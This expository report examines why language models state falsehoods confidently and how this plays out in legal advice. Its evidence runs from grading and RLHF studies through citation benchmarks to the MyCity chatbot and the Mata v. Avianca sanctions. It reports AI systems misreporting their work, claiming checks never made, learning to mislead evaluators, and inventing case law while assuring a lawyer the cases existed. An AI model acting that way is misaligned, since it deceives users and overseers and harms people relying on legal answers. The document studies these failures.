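| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under ordinary grading, a model should name a deadline even if it has only a 25% chance of being right. If the penalty for wrong answers is large enough, it should abstain even when that chance is 60%.

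The ranking of two models in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, depends on how they are graded. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 3, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. Abstaining on every question would score 0, higher than either model, although neither was answering under that rule.

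Experiments support the claim that the reward used in training can lead models to guess. *TruthRL* (2025) trained models with two kinds of reward. When errors and abstentions earned the same reward, the models quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely. When abstentions earned more than errors, the models kept abstaining on some questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. The larger claim, that public leaderboards push developers to use rewards that encourage guessing, is an inference about the developers' incentives.

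If leaderboards exert this pressure, developers respond to it in very different ways. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most, so frequent abstention was not a sign that a model was good at noticing when it should abstain.

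### Raters who dislike hedges

Many developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike hedges, the chat model should learn to leave them out.

Raters seem to dislike hedges, though only slightly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched several public datasets of human comparisons for words of certainty and uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to ones with phrases like "I'm certain". The differences were much larger in the scores of a reward model trained on such comparisons. On questions about capital cities, openings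 such as "It's" averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. This pattern fits the usual tone of advice, which is "You have 30 days" rather than "I am absolutely certain that you have 30 days".

Raters may have rejected the hedged texts because they were worse in other ways. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. One copy had a random score from 0 to 3 and the other a score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. The researchers also compared chat models before and after preference training and found that stated confidence was concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards.

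Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but later work confirms that post-training as a whole still damages calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open base models with their chat versions on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence by token probabilities. Average accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The chat format accounted for less than 0.03 of that increase.

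Huang and colleagues found an even larger effect on the worst errors, the near-certain ones, which are wrong answers with at least 95% token probability. In their five pairs of models, these errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The paper gives inconsistent counts for some individual models, so the range is more trustworthy than any one figure. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, far too little to explain a tenfold rise. When the researchers gave the chat models the same plain prompts as the base models, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common. In 68% of cases, the chat model repeated the same false answer when the researchers sampled it again.

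But preference training is only one part of post-training, and researchers get different results when they test the parts separately. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same material using different methods. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, both made its confidence less reliable.

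One explanation for confident guesses is mathematical. In supervised fine-tuning, a model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its examples. If 70% of similar examples have answer A, it should give A a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning instead keeps raising the probability of whichever answer earns even slightly more reward, until the model is nearly certain. Direct preference optimisation widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers and has no term that keeps the probabilities realistic.

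The supervised result may not carry over to ordinary chat training. Xie and colleagues trained the model on the same seven kinds of task they tested it on, including questions about whether its own answers were right. Huang and colleagues followed one family of Llama models through several stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning had already concentrated probability on fewer answers. The effect probably depends more on what the training examples teach than on what the method is called.

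*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence that preference training can make models abstain more. It tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training generally made the model better at abstaining when it should. But on questions that left out a necessary fact, such as a tenant asking for a deadline without giving a location, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions.

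Human dislike of hedges probably explains part of the flat, assertive tone of chat models, but it cannot explain how often current ones guess. In the Arctic test, one OpenAI model abstained on 0% of the questions and another on 63% of the same questions. Human raters' tastes are very unlikely to have differed that much between the two, so other choices by the developer must matter, such as the reward for abstaining or the examples used in fine-tuning.

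### The model's own words

A chat model predicts its next words partly from those it has already written. As the previous section described, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. GPT-5.2 also gave percentages 11 points higher for its "own" answers, and the gap was 22 points when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". On open-ended versions of the same multiple-choice questions, the six open models' percentages were still 16.5 points higher on average.

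In the main experiment, the model rated all four options in turn, so it had not necessarily produced the answer it was rating. Only one option can be right, so a consistent model's four ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method of asking, when the options appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Presenting an answer as the model's own was enough to raise the model's confidence in it.

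The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it does suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, isn't the main influence on these ratings, because sycophancy would have raised confidence in the user's answers.

The own-answer effect may explain why a model keeps expressing confidence in a deadline it guessed, but it cannot explain the initial guess. A user who replies "How sure are you?" is asking about text in the model's own turn, which is where these models overstated their confidence most. The experiments measured ratings on questions with definite answers, so any effect on the wording of long advice is still an inference.

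### Whether reasoning helps

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which should give them more chances to notice missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer as asked. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A reply counted as abstention if it pointed out what was missing or expressed uncertainty, so the model didn't have to refuse.

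Training for reasoning made the models worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that other developers had built them from, and abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning models improve most. When the researchers deleted key information from a problem, the models often invented it. Letting one model, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. More reasoning effort had mixed effects in OpenAI's o1.

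Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concluded that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. The likely cause is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards definite, correct answers. A comparison within the Tülu 3 series showed that this training stage reduced abstention, but the researchers' explanation that the reward itself is to blame is still a hypothesis. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer models abstain far more.

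Extra reasoning has not reliably fixed overconfidence in numerical estimates either. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give a range for each that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. At higher reasoning effort, the models gave wider ranges, but these did not contain the true figure significantly more often. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true figure 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

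*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that more reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at predicting how confident expert panels were in scientific statements. On statements from climate reports, the model overstated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens.

The best evidence on the other side is *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one trivia set, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B was about as accurate as the ordinary version (73% and 72%), but its expected calibration error was 0.042 instead of 0.129. The ordinary version put more than 80% of its answers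 in two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%. The reasoning version used a wider range, although it rarely went below 55%. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed passages in which a model considered alternatives or went back over its work.

These findings can be reconciled because the studies tested different things. Yoon and colleagues asked answerable questions and required a confidence rating for each one, while Kirichenko and colleagues asked unanswerable questions and checked whether the model mentioned the problem unprompted. Reasoning can make a model better at rating its answers when asked, while the reward for definite answers makes it less likely to volunteer a doubt. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that it also matters when confidence is measured. After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but gave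 the most useful signal of the methods tested once it had finished reasoning.

People seeking advice rarely ask for a confidence rating, so testing whether a model abstains when it lacks needed information is more relevant to them than testing its stated confidence. The dog's owner needs the model to ask how much the dog weighs, because a well-calibrated percentage that appears only on request would not protect the dog.

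### Claims to have checked

As the first section described, models sometimes claim to have reviewed files they never opened, or describe images nobody supplied. Tests show that this happens, but explanations of why it happens are mostly inference.

Part of the explanation is probably the same as for rare facts. People normally write sentences like "I have reviewed all the documents" after reviewing them. A model can learn that such a sentence belongs in a finished report without learning to write it only after doing the work. Unless another part of the system compares the report with a log of the files the model opened, nothing ensures that they match.

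Grading may then reinforce the habit of claiming checks that were never made. A rater who sees only the final report can't tell whether the model made the check. "I confirmed this against the current rules" looks better than "I didn't look this up", so the false claim may earn a higher score unless the rater looks at the log. The incentive to guess is similar, since admitting a gap loses points there too.

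An experiment on a related problem supports this account. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models with an ordinary, imperfect reward and with one given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when wrong. With the accurate reward, evaluators of the programs became better calibrated. On the question-answering task, the accurate reward made answers more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Human approval is therefore a poor substitute for checking the work, and a developer who trains on approval alone may reward models for saying that they checked it.

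## Legal advice: tests of what models assert about the law

Most tests of legal answers count false statements that a model presents as fact, usually called hallucinations. These tests measure accuracy, not how sure the wording sounds, but they are still relevant to certainty because a legal citation sounds certain by its form. When a model invents a case, it includes parties, a court, a volume and a page number, so the citation looks just like a real one.

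### The first large tests

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested general chat models on US federal court cases and counted the answers that did not match the legal facts. The test had more than 800,000 questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%. The models did worse on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and they tended to accept a false premise in a question, as Law360 reported in *Researchers Find Legal Errors 'Pervasive' In Top AI Models*. They also struggled to predict which of their own answers were hallucinations, so a user would have gained little by asking them how sure they were.

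There were too many answers to check by hand, so for questions about what a case had decided, the researchers compared two of a model's answers with each other instead of looking up the case. This method misses any false holding that a model repeats. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of these stated holdings against Westlaw, a commercial database of US law, and found hallucinations in all but 42.

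Legal publishers offered retrieval from legal databases as the remedy, and some vendors advertised their research tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study of LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, which Demir compares with 58% for general models. The two studies used different questions, so the gap does not measure the effect of retrieval. But Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind *Hallucination-Free?*, reports that the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 and calls the improvement substantial. It adds that the vendors had offered no hard evidence for their claims and had not precisely defined "hallucination".

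Retrieval helps less in law than one might expect, because a rule can be real and current and still not govern the case, as with the appeal deadline in the first section. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, for instance when one repeals another or extends its validity. They gave the models the relevant documents, sometimes after altering a date, an exception or the relation between two provisions. The prompt allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed misleading. In a parallel test in medicine, models reliably benefited from verified sources, but in law they had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones and were overconfident when the text was altered. Larger models deferred more to false authority.

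The models were mostly small or mid-sized. The largest were an open model with 120 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The altered documents also made the test harsh, since a lawyer given an official-looking regulation with a wrong date might well rely on it too until she checked it elsewhere. But a search engine can create much the same situation by accident if it returns a repealed regulation.

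### Invented sources since 2024

The best models now invent far fewer sources, but the decline has not been steady. Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like those in which fabricated citations had reached courts, and gave the prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its volume and page number belonged to a different case.

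The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. At GPT-5.1's rate, a document with 15 citations would contain one hallucinated citation on average. The total rate of citation errors is higher, because these figures exclude real cases cited for claims they do not support.

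The newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Other documents had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o model that favoured the most obscure cases. Obscure cases are harder to check and, like other rare facts, easier for a model to get wrong. But obscurity can't fully explain the later rise in false citations, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and one of them had the fewest false citations of any release.

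GPT-5.1's rate in this study was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, so Demir is too pessimistic in taking the study as evidence that the problem is not fading. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues also limit the finding to free and low-cost models, though those are the models that people without a lawyer are most likely to use.

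Results from late 2026 are better for the strongest models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and, in one setting, made them cite statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none of the sections they cited. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, invented 19.2%, and GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. Even a version of GLM with further training on law invented 11.1%.

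The near-zero rates for Thai statutes are consistent with the 6.57% rate for American cases. A country has a limited number of statutes, which other documents cite repeatedly, while CourtListener alone matches more than 18 million case citations. The models in the Thai test are also newer. It seems fair to conclude that users of leading models in 2026 face a much lower risk from invented statutes than users in 2023 did, but these results don't support the same conclusion about case law on a free service.

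### Stated confidence on Indian contract cases

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested whether AI services sound less sure when they get the law wrong, which citation counts do not show. They used 60 short problems in Indian contract law, based on decided cases but with names, dates and places removed to make the cases harder to recognise. In early 2026 they gave the problems to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of the search service Perplexity, and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp. They asked each service for a verdict, the statute behind it, and its confidence from 1 to 10.

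The researchers defined a high-confidence error rate:

high-confidence error rate = (wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 / all verdicts) × 100%

| Service | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |

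ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI had nearly the same mean confidence ratings, though their accuracy ranged from 68% to 88%. Meta AI's mean rating was slightly higher than Perplexity's, but its answers were less accurate. If a rating of 9 out of 10 means 90%, which is only a rough reading, ChatGPT was overconfident by about 6 percentage points, Perplexity by 11 and Meta AI by 23.

The high-confidence error rate depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a service that rated every verdict 10 would still have a low rate if it was seldom wrong. Among wrong verdicts alone, ChatGPT gave a rating of 9 or 10 to four of seven, Perplexity to nine of 14, and Meta AI to all 19. A user who double-checked only the verdicts that Meta AI rated below 9 would therefore have caught none of its mistakes.

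In one test problem on Indian law, Perplexity produced a "7-day cure period" that does not exist. A buyer whose seller breaks a contract may hire someone else to perform it and recover the cost, but only after giving at least 30 days' written notice. Another test problem concerned a 2018 amendment that made courts more ready to order a party to carry out a contract. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024, which left the question open. Meta AI treated it as settled and gave its confidence as 10.

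John and colleagues suggest that decades of older judgments in the training data outweigh a recent change in the statute. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The three services got 7, 6 and 5 right out of ten problems on the amendment and related changes, and 8, 7 and 6 right out of ten control problems on damages and contract terms. Each service got only one fewer problem right on the changed law, and the researchers say their design can't establish the cause.

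The prompt probably raised the confidence ratings. It told each service to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict, which leaves little room to say that the law is unsettled. John and colleagues acknowledge this pressure. The ratings also seem to have been partly a matter of following the answer format. After the last problem, Meta AI made up 30 more problems and gave each a verdict, an invented authority and a high confidence score.

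The second part of the study surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% said they had come across a fabricated case citation from an AI tool, and 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The researchers think that bad experiences may teach students to check, but it is at least as likely that students who check more discover more fabrications. The survey didn't show students any of the verdicts from the first part, so it didn't test whether they would have noticed the errors.

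### Mistakes with real citations

As models get better at citing real law, their remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, tested AI-written briefs in 2026 using American case law and federal court records. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

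Harvey has a commercial interest in such tests. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the company presents its wider Legal Agent Benchmark as a way for law firms to decide which work to give to AI agents. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener and supplied the test's data, so her account isn't fully independent either. Her account identifies the kinds of mistake that remain but not how common they are. But a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own industry's failures, so the list is more believable than a vendor's claim of success would be.

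Citing a superseded case is unwarranted because the source is no longer current. A needless concession is also unwarranted, even when nothing in it is false. If a model drafting a brief writes "The defendant does not dispute that notice was timely," the sentence is ordinary, but it commits the client to a position without good grounds. The tone won't help a reader spot the problem, since lawyers write briefs confidently whether their arguments are strong or weak.

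A missing argument is even harder to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors that appear in a document, such as a misquotation, from omissions, which nobody can find without redoing the research. It cites a New York judge who named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, for example when they ignore binding appeal court decisions. Hicks similarly argues that only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice the concession or the missing argument. Other mistakes are easier to catch, according to Hicks, because a free lookup tool finds an invented case and a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to a decision, finds a case that is no longer good law.

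Independent testing also finds that models have trouble weighing authorities against one another. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* gives AI agents realistic questions about US law and tools for searching cases and the web. Every model scored 6 to 17 percentage points lower on questions that required it to combine the law of several courts, jurisdictions or legal regimes. Models that searched more did not necessarily score higher. Claude Fable 5 used about 40 tool calls per task and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 173, but their scores were similar.

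### People without a lawyer

These tests mostly measure how models perform for people who know what to ask. Claude Fable 5 leads Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56%. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such scores are an upper bound, because a lawyer has already sorted the facts, removed the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached. They know of no legal benchmark without this preparation. Yet about three-quarters of the roughly twenty million cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer.

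People without legal training often leave out the fact that decides their question. In a Federal Judicial Center survey that Lou and Shin cite, judges and court clerks complained about filings from self-represented people that omitted material information or buried it in a long story. Someone asking how long they have to appeal may not think to mention that the opponent is a federal agency. A lawyer would ask, but models often fill in missing details without saying so. They did this 41.1% of the time in a study by Yang and colleagues, also cited by Lou and Shin. The answer then seems to apply to the user's case, though it relies on details the model made up.

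A long message can make this worse. Earlier research found that models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long text. Lou and Shin also cite work in which leading models became more confident as they received more context, even though the context did not contain the answer. A tenant who writes three pages about a dispute without saying which city she lives in could therefore get a more confident answer than one who writes a single line, with no better grounds for it.

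In a small test, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and added typing errors or surrounded the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell in three small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4.1, and the ranking of the models changed. Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions from the test. All three models are now old, and one typing error every two to four words is more than most people make. Nobody has yet measured how much worse current models do on questions written by self-represented people. This is a large gap because developers and researchers often say that legal AI will help these people.

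A model can also err by accepting a user's mistaken premise, such as a popular misconception about the law. Suppose a tenant believes that he may stop paying rent whenever the landlord fails to make repairs, and asks how to word the notice. Whether he may do so depends on local law and on steps he may not have taken. By simply drafting the notice, the model would confirm his belief without stating it. Lou and Shin regard this kind of error as probably the most likely bad outcome, as well as the most worrying. The direct evidence they cite, from Dahl and colleagues, concerns models from 2023, so the present rate is uncertain.

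Lay readers also have trouble judging the weight of a source. Courts must follow some decisions (binding authority) and may consider others but need not follow them (persuasive authority). A New York trial court has to follow the appeal court above it but not a court in Ohio. A lawyer can usually tell the difference from the name of the court in the citation. To most other people, an Ohio case that says what they hoped looks like proof. Even if they open the link and confirm that the quotation is accurate, they can still lose in New York because the court there doesn't have to follow the case.

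People without lawyers also have a harder time checking cases because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI tools fabricate cases. Free American archives have gaps, but Canada's free CanLII database contains most court opinions from every Canadian jurisdiction, so a court there can reasonably expect anyone to verify that a case exists.

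People without a lawyer may still benefit from AI. Liu and colleagues note that courts see them as the group with the most to gain, and many of them would otherwise get no advice. However, they need to be told which facts would change an answer, whereas a lawyer can work with a confident draft because she will question it herself.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service. In its announcement, the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", as the local news organisation THE CITY (2024) later reported.

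In 2024 reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's MyCity chatbot and found that it was advising businesses to break the law. When The Markup asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, the bot replied: "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." Quartz compared this answer with the city's website and found that it was wrong. New York City has banned discrimination based on a lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance, since 2008, with some exceptions.

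The answer reads like an official rule. It opens with "No", uses the language of legal requirement without hedging, and appeared on a government website. A landlord who relied on it could have broken the law, and a tenant who read it might have given up a valid complaint. Even an unqualified "Yes" would have been slightly too strong, because a warranted answer would have been that landlords generally may not refuse such tenants, with a few exceptions.

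The bot got the rule wrong even though the city had promised answers drawn from its own pages and the correct rule was on its website. Outsiders couldn't tell whether retrieval had missed the right page or the model had misread what it found. Either way, the promise of an official source made the wrong answer more believable. The reporters chose their questions to test the bot, so their findings don't give an error rate for ordinary use.

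The city kept the bot online. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas" (Brooklyn Eagle, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024) but argued that it needed real-world use to improve (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Although the bot was meant to explain the rules to business owners, the city strengthened its disclaimer to tell visitors to double-check its information and not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice".

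Some answers later improved, and the city limited the questions the bot would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* still concluded that the bot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot unusable and said he would shut it down to help close a budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, and StateScoop reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the bot was offline by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first reports that it was telling businesses to break the law.

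## Court sanctions over fabricated and misattributed citations

Nobody knows how many business owners acted on the MyCity chatbot's wrong answers, but errors in court cases are better documented. A lawyer who relies on a model's false statement of law has to put it in a filing, where the opponent has good reason to check it. The judge may then explain in a published decision what went wrong. These decisions cover only the errors that someone noticed.

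### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", that limit.

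Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what the lawyers did next. Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years in state courts, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, then stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limit. It cited no cases. Even the qualification was doubtful, because courts have generally held that the Convention aims to set a uniform limit across countries. Schwartz then asked for "case law in support", for "specific holdings" and for "more cases".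 Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

Each of these prompts assumed that supporting cases existed. ChatGPT should have answered that it could not identify any, but Schwartz had asked for one side of an argument, and ChatGPT supplied it.

ChatGPT invented six decisions that Schwartz used. The best known, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real federal appeal judges, but its docket number and its page in the Federal Reporter, the standard series of federal appeal decisions, belonged to other cases. The text made little sense. It began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion. It also contained misattributed citations. For example, it cited a real case about penalties for lawyers' misconduct to support a point about bankruptcy. Another invented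 decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz had only summaries and excerpts of the opinions. Because he was not admitted to practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had checked its style but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* without finding it, but the two lawyers still submitted ChatGPT's excerpts and said these were what an "online database" had made available.

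Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he told the court that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested he had asked before relying on the cases. In June he said he had asked only after Castel's order of 4 May threatening sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. If so, the assurance came two months after the filing and can't have caused it. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

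Schwartz said he had initially trusted the cases because they looked authentic, with captions, judges from the right places and detailed facts. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel did not believe that this trust lasted until May, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief and the court's orders, and had searched for *Varghese* himself. The convincing form of the citations may explain the first filing, but it does not adequately explain his conduct over the following two months.

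In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### How penalties vary

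A lawyer's candour once a mistake is discovered still matters a great deal. In August 2026 a federal judge in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review (Choe-Groves, 2026). She contrasted his conduct with the lawyers' silence in *Mata*, accepted that he understood how serious the mistake was, and warned that another one in the same case might bring sanctions.

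Lawyers who are evasive fare worse. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York who had already ended a case through sanctions ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In November, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases. Her record also included other misconduct, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts.

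Other courts have ordered larger payments or different remedies. A court in Oregon ordered payment of about $109,700, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals imposed sanctions in March 2026, and the Alabama Supreme Court imposed a filing ban.

Most cases end with much milder consequences. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. The 50 newest entries in a copy from early 2026 involve 28 people representing themselves, 21 lawyers and a prosecutor. A warning is the only outcome listed for 16 of the self-represented people, but for only four of the lawyers. Only three entries list a penalty amount, and the highest is $7,000. Some of these courts had not yet decided on a sanction, so penalties may have followed.

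A court may excuse reliance on a more trustworthy source. In *Gharavi v. Google*, one of the 50 entries, a declaration cited a Wisconsin case that did not exist. The court found that the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, an established research service, and refused to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

### Invented law in official decisions

Judges can also miss fabricated citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on non-existent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 because her brief on appeal cited more invented cases. A judge's signature gives readers a much better reason to trust such an order than a chatbot's tone does.

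In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in England recorded her reasons for continuing to prosecute a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. She cited a 2024 decision called *R v J* three times. The CPS disclosed the record in October, and the boy's lawyers discovered that *R v J* did not exist. The prosecutor then said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords case from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that her legal propositions weren't in that case either.

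The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled on 29 October that the error made no difference to the boy's challenge. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges considered whether the principles she had applied were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. The decision survived because the prosecutor had stated the law correctly, although the case she cited did not exist and so was no evidence that she had.

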